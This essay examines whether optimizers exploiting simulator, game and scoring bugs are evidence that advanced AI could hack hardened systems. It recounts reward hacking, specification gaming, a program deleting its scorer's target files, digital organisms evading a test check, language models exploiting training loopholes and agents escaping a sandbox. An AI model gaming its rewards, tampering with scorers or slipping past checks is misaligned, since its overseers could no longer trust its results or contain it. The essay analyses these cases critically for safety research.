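# What Trained Agents' Exploits of Environment Bugs Show About Superhuman Hacking

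## Background: trained agents, their environments and software vulnerabilities

Computer programs that learn by trial and error sometimes reach high scores by using flaws their designers did not know about. The flaw may be in a physics simulator, a video game, or the machines on which a laboratory tests its AI models. Some writers on AI safety treat these episodes as small-scale evidence about computer security. They reason that if a fairly simple learning program finds flaws its makers overlooked, a far more capable AI would find flaws in real systems that no defender had thought of. Following this argument requires the basic vocabulary of both machine learning and computer security.

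### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program with numerical rewards instead of worked examples. The program that learns and decides is called the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter that sets out the formal problem, defines the environment as everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and the next state. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Nobody tells the agent which actions are good, so it has to find out by trying them, including ones it has never tried before.

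A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), describes the environment mathematically. It gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ and gives reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent need not know this function. Its task is to maximize the expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards, G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, where T is the last step of an episode. An episode is one attempt with a natural end, such as a single game or a trip through a maze. A reset then puts the environment back in a standard starting state, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. An agent can therefore crash a simulated car ten thousand times and lose only computing time.

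The chapter's worked example is an office robot that collects empty cans. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also drive home to recharge. Each can earns 1 point and driving home earns 0. If the robot searches on a low battery, it may run out of power. People then have to rescue and recharge it, and it loses 3 points.

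Suppose the designer had left out the 3-point penalty. Driving home and letting the battery die would each take one step without cans and end with a full battery, since the office staff would recharge a dead robot. But a robot that searched until its battery died would pick up extra cans first, so it would always do better by the score than one that drove home. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. In this example the score differs from what the designer wanted, but the software has no bug. The chapter gives a similar warning about chess, where an agent rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. In other cases of reward hacking, the agent gets its points through a bug.

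The chapter also places the computation of the reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. In the formalism this separation holds by convention, but in practice an engineer has to enforce it. On a real computer, the reward comes from a program stored in files, and whether the agent's actions can reach that program depends on how the machine is configured. The environment therefore includes everything the agent's actions can affect and everything its observations can come from, including the software and hardware that run the task, which is more than designers usually have in mind.

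### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, which may be policies, body plans for simulated creatures or circuit layouts. It runs each candidate through the whole task, keeps the ones that score best, and fills the next generation with random variations on them. A candidate does not learn while it runs. The search uses only the final score, usually called fitness, and doesn't track which states the candidate passed through or which of its actions earned the points. This wastes a lot of information, but the search can still work well when good candidates are common or there is plenty of computing time.

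Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search are both optimizers, processes that search for behaviour that scores high on a given measure. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay on reinforcement learning outside the laboratory, points out that such an optimizer has access only to its world and the tools it has for changing it. The designer's intention influences both processes only through the score.

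*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life, describes how an optimizer can find a bug that nobody knew was there. Researchers commonly begin with a simulation of a physical problem, and the simulation contains small errors and badly handled edge cases. A candidate that happens to benefit from an error scores higher than its rivals, so the next generation contains more like it, and the error influences the results more with each round. In one case, simulated creatures shrank to a few cells because small bodies made the simulator advance in coarse time steps. The search found this exploit through random variation and scoring, without any concept of a bug.

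### Language models that use a computer

Most current concern is with a newer kind of agent, built on a large language model. Developers first train such a model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and then apply reinforcement learning. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast two ways of applying it. In the earlier method, an episode lasts one step, in which the model replies to a prompt and a scoring program rates the reply. In the later method, which they call agentic reinforcement learning, an episode runs over many steps. The model can write text and also issue commands that call a tool or change something in its surroundings. It observes only part of the state of the world at any moment. Reward may arrive when it completes the task, when it makes partial progress, or both. A typical source is a set of automated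 tests that the model's code has to pass.

A language model by itself only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus a harness, the ordinary code around it. The harness builds the prompts, runs the tool calls the model writes, returns the results, and keeps the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing going without a person guiding each step. With a suitable harness, the model can use a computer much as an employee would, by running programs, reading files and browsing the web.

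Fixing software is a common training exercise. As the software-security vendor ZeroPath describes it, the model receives code that fails one test, edits the code, and earns its reward if the tests then pass. Training repeats this across thousands of code bases and reinforces the attempts that scored well. The exercise is attractive because a program can check the result in a second. But the program checks whether the tests pass, and a model can make them pass without repairing the fault.

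Developers know about this gap and try to close it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed people about the market in training environments for language models. Tasks in mathematics and coding came first, and growth has since shifted toward office work such as filing reports or handling spreadsheets. The interviewees consistently said that a good environment resists reward hacking, and that achieving this takes many rounds of revision. NIST, the United States standards institute, likewise says that models will converge on unintended solutions unless developers design training tasks carefully.

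*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a direct test of whether language models learn to exploit loopholes in their training environments. The models were trained on four small games, each with a structural loophole. One loophole involved tampering with the reward, and another involved the model's evaluation of its own work. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being instructed to. The experimenters had built in the loopholes themselves, so the result is evidence about whether training leads models to exploit a loophole that exists, but weaker evidence about loopholes that the designers did not know of.

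### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a rule the system's makers meant it to enforce. For example, an online shop might have a page that shows past orders, where customers are meant to see only their own. The programmer made the page check that the visitor has logged in, but forgot to make it check that the order belongs to that visitor. The missing check is a vulnerability, and a sequence of actions that uses it to read a stranger's order is an exploit. The term "exploit" also applies when a game-playing agent gains points through a glitch, although the game may have no rule against it.

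The missing check is a zero-day vulnerability as long as nobody who could repair the page knows about it. The name refers to the zero days that defenders have had to prepare. A zero-day need not involve a new idea. Programmers have forgotten this sort of check on many websites, and security specialists treat forgotten permission checks as one attack class, a kind of vulnerability or technique with many instances. Finding a new instance on one shop's website is different from inventing a new attack class. Claims about what a superhuman attacker would discover can refer to either, and evidence for the first is far easier to find.

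Suppose the shop's programmer adds the missing check. The login page might still take slightly longer to reject a person who has an account than a person who does not. Anyone who can time the responses precisely enough could then learn who shops there, even though no page displays that information. This timing difference is a side channel, a physical effect of a computation through which information or influence passes. Heat, power consumption and radio emission can also be side channels. They are difficult for defenders because a program may leak information while doing exactly what its specification requires.

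A flaw can also lie in an assumption outside the code. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, recounts how companies sent commercial email with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control. The companies presumably assumed that replies would go nowhere, but somebody registered the domain and began to receive whatever people and mail servers sent back, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

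Since defenders cannot find every flaw, they also try to limit what one flaw can do. One way is to run a program in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the program from reaching anything outside. Web browsers use sandboxes to contain the code of the pages they open. AI developers use them to contain agents, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs some of its training and evaluation tasks in them. But a sandbox is also software, with its own flaws and connections to other programs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, agents got out of their sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability in a program called Artifactory.

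A hardened system is one that its owners have built and maintained to withstand deliberate attack. elspood, who has more than twenty years of professional experience in attack and defence, writes in *Security Mindset* that a system will not have a security feature unless someone designs it in. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, even treat every crash as a security flaw, because a crash shows that the program has behaved in a way its programmers did not plan for.

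Arbital uses notation from logic to explain why security engineering is harder than ordinary engineering. A bridge builder has to show that *there exists* a design that stands up, whereas a security engineer has to show that *there exists* a design such that *for all* attacks the opponent can think of, the attack fails. Failed attacks in the past are some evidence that a design meets this requirement, but they can't prove it. A more capable opponent can also think of more attacks against the same system.

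### Capture-the-flag tests

Security professionals measure skill at breaking into computer systems with an exercise called capture the flag. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, inside a program or machine that they have deliberately made vulnerable. A contestant who submits the right string has normally broken in to get it. The first widely recognised contest took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1996. In the simplest format, contestants solve separate challenges for points. In another, each team runs its own copy of the same services and has to keep them working and fix their vulnerabilities while attacking the other teams' copies.

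The format suits AI agents well. The tester places an agent in a sandbox with a target and a set of tools, and a short program compares the agent's answer with the stored flag. No one has to read through what the agent did to score it. But because the program checks only the flag, an agent that obtained it without breaking into the target, for instance by reading it from the scoring program, would receive the same score.

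A capture-the-flag challenge also differs from a real target because whoever made the challenge planted a weakness and knows that a solution exists. The operator of a hardened system has tried to leave no weaknesses and does not know whether any remain.

If weak optimizers find flaws that designers missed, what follows about a far stronger optimizer facing a system built to resist it? Some writers think the known cases illustrate a general rule that search under pressure finds whatever openings exist, and stronger search finds more of them. Others reply that an undefended simulator that allows retries without penalty is a poor guide to systems whose owners expect attacks, watch for them and penalize failed attempts.

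## What makes a channel unmodeled

Collections of AI mishaps include both cases where an optimizer used a flaw in the software and cases where the software worked as intended but the designers had asked for the wrong thing. Only the first kind has an obvious connection to breaking into computers, so anyone who offers these cases as evidence about hacking has to sort them first.

### Two descriptions of one environment

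Let T be the environment's real transition probabilities, the chances of each next state after an action, and let T′ be the probabilities its designer believes it has. The scoring rule is the same under both. J(π, T) is the expected score a policy π earns in the real environment, and J(π, T′) is the expected score it would earn if the designer were right. A policy uses an unmodeled channel when J(π, T) is higher than J(π, T′) because of transitions where T and T′ differ.

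Suppose the can-collecting office robot now earns 1 point for each can it drops into a bin. Every can rolls out through a hole in the back of the bin, but the designer believes that cans stay in. A robot that stands by the bin and drops in the same can over and over might score 40 in an afternoon. It would score 1 if the designer were right, so the gap is 39 points.

A standard identity in reinforcement learning traces such a gap to single steps:

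J(π, T) − J(π, T′) = Σ E[ W′(s′ under T) − W′(s′ under T′) ]

Here W′(s′) is the number of points for arriving in s′ plus the number the designer would expect the policy to earn afterward. The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and E averages over what the policy actually encounters. Steps on which T and T′ agree add nothing. In the example, each can that rolls out gives the robot 1 more point to earn where the designer expected none. This happens 39 times before the last drop and accounts for the whole gap.

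Training ranks policies by J(π, T), the only score anyone can measure, so it drops the policies whose scores a designer's mistake lowers and keeps those whose scores it raises. Even if a designer's mistakes lower scores as often as they raise them, the designer will therefore learn mostly about the mistakes that raise scores.

Identifying an unmodeled channel means comparing one score in two environments, whereas definitions of reward hacking usually make a different comparison. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) compares a system's scores in one environment on the proxy it pursues and on the true objective, where it ends up doing worse.

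Whether a channel is unmodeled also depends on what the designer knows. If he learns about the hole in the bin, the robot scores 40 under both T and T′. The channel is no longer unmodeled, but if he keeps the scoring rule, he has a bad scoring rule. Similarly, whether a vulnerability is a zero-day depends on whether the vendor knows about it.

The definition needs one more stipulation, because people rarely work out everything that follows from what they know. A chess player who walks into an unexpected checkmate knew all the rules. T′ is therefore best read one step at a time, by asking the designer what would happen next if the agent took a given action in a given state. If every answer is right, T and T′ agree, however surprising the result. Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol astonished professionals who knew the rules of Go. The programmer of the online shop with the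 missing permission check would fail this test, because he would say that the site blocks a customer who requests a stranger's order.

### Wrong behaviour and missing state

A designer can include something in his model of the environment and still be wrong about how it behaves. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designer knew about the legs and the ground and was wrong only about how they could interact. Agents that rode on top of boxes in a simulated game of hide-and-seek are another example.

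In one such experiment, researchers could come close to running T and T′ separately. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The network was T, and the real game, which it was meant to match, can stand in for T′. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agent found a way of moving that kept the imitation monsters from firing. Fireballs that had begun to form went out. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy looks good in the network but fails in the real game, usually because it visits states where the network is wrong. They also noted that their agent could read the network's hidden internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

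The designer can also leave out part of the real state. The true state is then a pair (s, u), where s is the part the designer has in mind and u is everything else, such as the host machine, the network or the scoring program's files. The designer implicitly assumes that u stays fixed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. The experimenters stored the correct outputs in text files and scored each candidate by how closely its output matched them. After several generations, many candidates received perfect scores at once, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, so the scoring code had nothing to compare outputs against and gave every candidate full marks. The other candidates had done nothing new, and their scores changed only because u had changed, so s alone could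 not explain the result.

The remedies differ as well. A careful designer can test a physics engine one interaction at a time. He can't write tests for channels he never thought of, so he has to limit what the agent can touch, for instance with a sandbox.

### Bad rewards, tampering and vulnerabilities

When T and T′ agree and the policy still does something unwanted, the reward is at fault. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down, which everyone involved knew was possible.

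Dharna and colleagues similarly distinguish a flawed reward signal from an insufficiently constrained environment, partly by whether the fix is to revise the reward or repair the environment. They call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment's constraints together specify the task. The fix is a poor guide, because the designer of the leaky bin could either mend the hole or stop rewarding the same can twice, and the original mistake would be the same. Terminology also varies. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the reward or the measurement, and uses "specification gaming" for the wider phenomenon.

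Reward tampering means changing the score or whatever computes it. Krakovna and colleagues also count changing preferences in somebody's head, which an agent acting in the real world may be able to influence. A channel is unmodeled if the designer didn't know about it, whether or not the agent uses it to tamper. The program that deleted the target files tampered through an unmodeled channel, while the robot with the hooked legs used one without tampering. Experimenters can also leave a reward open to tampering on purpose, and then the agent tampers through a channel they know about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts cases by where the exploit occurs and puts test rewriting, reward tampering and camera-angle tricks together at the level of the environment. This grouping is useful to someone protecting a scorer, but it mixes channels the designer knew about with unmodeled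 ones.

The security writer Bruce Schneier defines a vulnerability in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) as a bug that an attacker can deliberately trigger and take advantage of. The US tax law of 2017 contained a typing error that classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier calls this a bug and not a vulnerability, since nobody can use it to pay less. By that standard the hole in the bin would be a vulnerability, because the robot profits from it. But nobody put the bin there to stop robots from reusing cans. For questions about hacking, it matters whether someone meant to enforce a rule, because only then has anyone tried to keep the attacker out. Many vulnerabilities are also modeled. For example, an operator who has put off installing a repair knows where the system is open.

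### Four hard cases

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

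Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to reward shaping, which means giving some reward on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. In the simplest potential-based form, every state has a fixed value Φ and the bonus for a move is the rise in Φ, so the bonuses on a trip that ends where it began add up to zero. Points for reappearing targets, by contrast, add up on every lap. According to OpenAI, though, the points were part of the game, not a bonus the researchers added.

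Clark and Amodei do not say in their report whether they knew that targets reappear. If they knew, they understood each step but did not foresee the combined result. If they did not, they were wrong about one fact of the game, and the lagoon was, strictly speaking, an unmodeled channel. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have circled if the targets had been elsewhere, and conclude that one has to study the environment as well as the reward. Whether or not Clark and Amodei knew, the game worked as its programmers had built it to and the agent did not get past any barrier, so the boat race is a case of a badly stated goal and has almost no bearing on hacking.

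The tall creature is an even clearer case of a badly stated goal. Schneier mentions a simulated creature that grew tall enough to cross a distant finish line by falling over it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* records a version from Karl Sims's 1994 work that had no finish line. Sims scored his creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement but got tall, rigid bodies that toppled over, some with a somersault. The simulated physics was right, since real towers fall the same way.

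Krcah later bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and sometimes got a tower that didn't move. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and got a pole with a heavy head that kicked its foot up as it fell. Both measures failed even though he understood the simulated world correctly.

The robot vacuum is harder to classify. According to Schneier, a programmer in 2018 wanted his vacuum to stop bumping into furniture, so he rewarded it for not setting off its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. The programmer knew where the sensors were, so T and T′ probably agreed, and he had chosen a bad measure. Yet the robot also benefited from a blind spot in the monitoring. A robot hand in a 2017 experiment got approval in a similar way by hovering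 between the camera and an object, so that the human judge thought it had grasped the object. The vacuum is only slightly relevant to hacking, as a reminder that an optimizer will use gaps in monitoring without any notion of hiding.

The vacuum is also evidence against a limit Schneier proposes in *When AIs Start Hacking*, that people must first formalize all the rules of an environment in a way the computer can understand. Nobody formalized how the chairs worked, or told GenProg that programs can delete files. Both systems needed a score and some way of affecting the world, but the rest of the world's rules applied without anyone formalizing them.

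In the Volkswagen case, which came to light in 2015, engineers programmed the cars' computers to recognise an emissions test and switch on the emission controls only while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Scientists at West Virginia University discovered this by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. If the regulator counts as the designer, the case fits the definition exactly, because the regulator's model of a car left out a variable that recorded whether a test was under way. There was also a rule that someone meant to enforce. But the case involved no machine learning. People found the channel and knew they were cheating, so the case is evidence about people rather than trained agents.

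Schneier argues that an AI told to maximize performance and pass the test might arrive at the same trick. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case that supports him. Ofria wanted to stop self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria then made the inputs match normal conditions. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, and one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates down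 each line of descent.

Ofria's is the most relevant of these cases to hacking, because he had set up a check against one behaviour and random variation with selection got around it twice. But the check was simple, and he had not designed it with an opponent in mind.

### Does a shared form make the cases evidence?

The sliding robot exploited a simulator bug, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction, which can also occur in the real world. The robot's designer had made false assumptions about simulated physics. The designer of a system for directing traffic might likewise assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities, and a sufficiently clever agent could discover some. Such assumptions are mostly about details the designer never considered, and researchers will make more of them as tasks become too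 complex to think through.

The general claim is right that all designers, whether or not they work in a simulator, rely on some incomplete T′. But a gap in T′ is harmless unless the agent can reach it and gain from it, and the general claim gives no reason to expect that of any particular system. Many of the known exploits also wouldn't carry over to the real world, because physical law has no bugs. A real robot that hooked its legs together would probably fall over. Exploits could still exist in the things people have built, including software, but the traffic system meant to connect the simulator cases to the real world is hypothetical.

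A long list of specification gaming examples may contain few that resemble hacking. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 by 2020, but their definition of a task specification includes both the reward and the environment, so the boat race and the sliding robot both count. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* separates the two and says the field's most common surprise is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for.

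Gwern Branwen's essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes the resemblance more generally. A system is made of many small parts, which follow different rules from the few simple things it appears to consist of, such as walls, doors or passwords. A hacker studies how the parts actually behave (T in the notation above), while everyone else relies on the appearance (T′). For example, a video game's walls are numbers in memory, and a player who changes the right numbers can go through them. Similarly, a hotel burglar blocked by a guarded door cut through the wall from the next room.

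Branwen also claims that such backdoors must exist unless someone carefully engineers them away, because a property like "permission" does not exist at the level of bits. That conclusion is too strong. A high-level property can hold in every state a system can reach without being visible in any of its parts. For example, a program that starts at zero and only ever adds two will always hold an even number, although no transistor is even. Branwen's premise does imply that nothing guarantees such a property until someone has shown that it holds, and that the guarantee lasts only as long as the hardware behaves as assumed.

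Branwen's account of why optimizers find these openings is more persuasive. An evolutionary search has no picture of the system, so T′ can neither help nor mislead it, and it has to try things on T directly. This makes it unlike the hacker, who in Branwen's formula understands how the lower level works. The account also fits language models less well, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about what doors and passwords are for, and Branwen observes that people who know more of the map have more to unsee.

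Branwen finds the same form in stage magic, burglary, financial trades and puns. Nobody would treat a hole in a hotel wall as evidence that burglars can find flaws in web browsers, so the shared form alone is not enough to show that AIs will break into hardened systems. An observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Even if no AI could ever find a new way into a hardened system, simulated robots would still exploit bad physics to slide along the ground, because nobody built the simulator to withstand them. Seeing them do it should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate for hardened systems. Ofria's organisms should change the estimate somewhat more, because they kept doing what he had built his test to stop.

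## Exploits found in simulators, games and evolved circuits

The original cases date from 1994 to 2019, so they don't show what current systems can do. The optimizers were simple by present standards, and none of them could read a sentence or write a program. People who retell these cases tend to leave out how much search an exploit took and how easily it stopped working, and both details matter to the argument about hacking.

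### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics simulator. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps, and walls whose layout changed from game to game. An agent could push itself around, grab the nearest object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40 percent, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned 1 point at each step if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. The agents earned nothing for touching boxes or ramps.

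The hiders and seekers both learned by reinforcement learning, playing against opponents that improved along with them. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and climb in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move.

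Baker and colleagues thought that this would be the last strategy to emerge. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb onto the box from the ramp, and ride it across the arena to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing. It works because agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator let them do this even when they weren't standing on the floor. Grabbing a box binds the agent to it, so an agent that stands on a box, holds it and pushes itself forward takes the box along. A person couldn't move a real crate this way, because they would have only the crate to push against.

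The researchers had written these rules of movement themselves, yet according to Quanta Magazine they had predicted chasing, hiding and forts but not surfing. OpenAI also said it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies. Someone with the code could probably have worked out in a minute what happens when an agent on top of a box grabs it and pushes. Presumably nobody had asked, and someone answering without checking the code would have said that the box stays where it is. If so, surfing used an unmodeled channel, though a shallow one.

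Agents also found other flaws, according to a list from OpenAI that Packt Hub repeats. Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward, and hiders abused the contact physics to get rid of the ramps. In rare cases, a hider took a box and kept running, until the researchers penalized agents for leaving the play area. Baker and colleagues give counts of games only for the main strategies, so it is unclear how much search the ramp exploits took.

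Surfing also depended heavily on the training conditions. Baker and colleagues compared seven versions of the arena that differed in how much varied from game to game, and agents learned to surf in only three of them. They never surfed in arenas without interior walls. When the researchers cut the experience behind each update from 64,000 chunks of play to 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not even learn to lock the ramps away. The simulator had the flaw throughout, but agents would not have found it in a less varied arena or with a smaller training run.

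The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. The flaw remained, but seekers needed loose boxes to exploit it. The defence only partly worked, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything, and the hiders' average reward kept falling.

In a variant of the game, the hiders found an unexpected strategy that didn't rely on a physics error. They had to protect 50 pellets of food, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around the pellets. But the researchers had only stopped the seekers from moving themselves during the preparation phase, so the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

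### An Atari game

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, wanted to know whether a very simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could learn Atari games as well as more specialized methods. Their policy was a neural network that took in screen images and chose joystick movements. It had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, written together as θ. In each round they made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each, and played one game with every copy. They then moved θ toward the 50 copies that had scored best:

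θ′ = θ + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the noise in the best copy, ε₂ the noise in the second best, and so on. The weights w get smaller down the ranking, and σ sets the size of the noise. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours, and the researchers did three runs on each of eight games.

One of the games was Q\*bert, in which the player changes the colours of cubes in a pyramid by hopping on them. In one run, the agent learned to finish the first level and then hop around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the cubes began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gives the previous record as around 24,000 and adds that the game's counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times.

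The exploit was much less reliable than the record suggests. The researchers tested the trained network in 30 games that differed only in their starting conditions, and 22 ended with a low score. The average was 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is roughly what eight scores near a million and 22 small ones would produce. The other two training runs ended with averages of 16,673 and 5,137. None of the three had averaged more than 8,000 at a checkpoint within the first two hours. The network had apparently learned something close to one particular sequence of moves, which usually failed when the start was slightly different.

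A second exploit shows how hard it can be to tell a bug from a bad scoring rule. The agent waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life but earned enough points for killing the enemy to gain a new one, so it could repeat this indefinitely. If so, the game was working as its programmers wrote it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, to which Chrabaszcz contributed, instead attributes the same behaviour to a known bug in which the game fails to count the jump as a lost life.

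That collection also remarks that even the original developers of Q\*bert had not known about the blinking platforms after decades of play, but it concedes that they had made a different version, which greatly weakens the remark. The agent had played the port for the Atari 2600 home console, so the relevant designer is whoever wrote the port. Warren Davis, who had worked on the arcade game, said in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that he was not familiar with the ported code. He thought the behaviour didn't look right, but Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* also quotes him as doubting that the arcade version would do the same. In a forum thread that LS650 (2018) started, another user wondered whether a human player could reproduce the behaviour on real hardware. Since the researchers ran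 the game in an emulator, the fault could conceivably lie there.

### Errors in physics engines and other programs

Karl Sims, whose simulated creatures fell over instead of walking, also bred swimmers. His simulator calculated motion with Euler's method, which takes the current velocity and treats it as constant until the next time step. The error is negligible for slow movements and grows quickly for fast ones. A weight bobbing on a spring illustrates this, because Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

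1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the time step and ω is the rate of oscillation. If ωh is 0.01, the weight gains a hundredth of one percent per step. If ωh is 0.5, it gains 25 percent per step, and soon has far more energy than anyone put in. Some of Sims's creatures twitched small parts of their bodies very fast and used errors of this sort to shoot through the water. Others, bred for jumping, knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a way that set off a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

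Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, the creatures mentioned earlier that shrank to a few cells and so got coarser time steps. The coarser steps saved computation, but during a step the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program checked for a collision. The physics engine then pushed them out, which gave the robots free energy, and they vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. Cheney and colleagues had to increase the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum body size and change the formula for the time step.

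In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve a program to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls the pressure on them. A good program stops the aircraft without putting too much force on the cable, the airframe or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but almost at once he had programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. Feldt noticed only because the scores were implausibly good for such a hard problem. That warning is unreliable, because a program that had improved slowly to the same score might not have aroused suspicion.

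Another case from 1997 comes closer to an attack on software. Students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose move encoding let it choose squares extremely far away. It won many games by opening with such a move, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Overloading a program with input it cannot handle is a familiar kind of attack, and the network found one without any information about its opponents' memory. But the students wrote their programs to play against classmates and had no particular reason to prepare for hostile input.

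Fixing one flaw did not always prevent further exploits. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this. The next results also had very low energy, but broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Two flaws in one model are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, but they show that a model its users considered well tested could contain more than one.

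Ecarlat and colleagues deliberately disabled the motor of a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to be able only to push a small box around. The search found a way to open the gripper that the researchers had overlooked. The arm struck the box against the gripper hard enough to force the fingers apart, and the fingers then held the box firmly.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

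In most of these cases, an optimizer exploited a mistake in a simulation of physics. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved without a simulation, directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a square of 100 cells, configured by a string of 1,800 bits.

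The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. An engineer would normally compare the input with a clock or use a capacitor that takes a known time to charge, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the waves take a tenth of a millisecond or more to repeat, so the cells had to produce delays about 100,000 times longer than their own. Many people thought this was impossible.

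Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests, and took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else. Small effects in the measurement gave some credit to useless circuits that copied the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them unless the score was corrected. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the voltage was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed completely because it did not reward small improvements.

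By around generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible errors. Earlier circuits had produced waveforms that no digital designer would have accepted. The chip's designers intended its cells to work as logic gates, with outputs of 0 or 1, but Thompson noted that evolution is not guided by what the designers intended. Each cell is physically a group of transistors that strongly amplifies its input, and when connected in unusual ways it can also produce voltages between those two levels.

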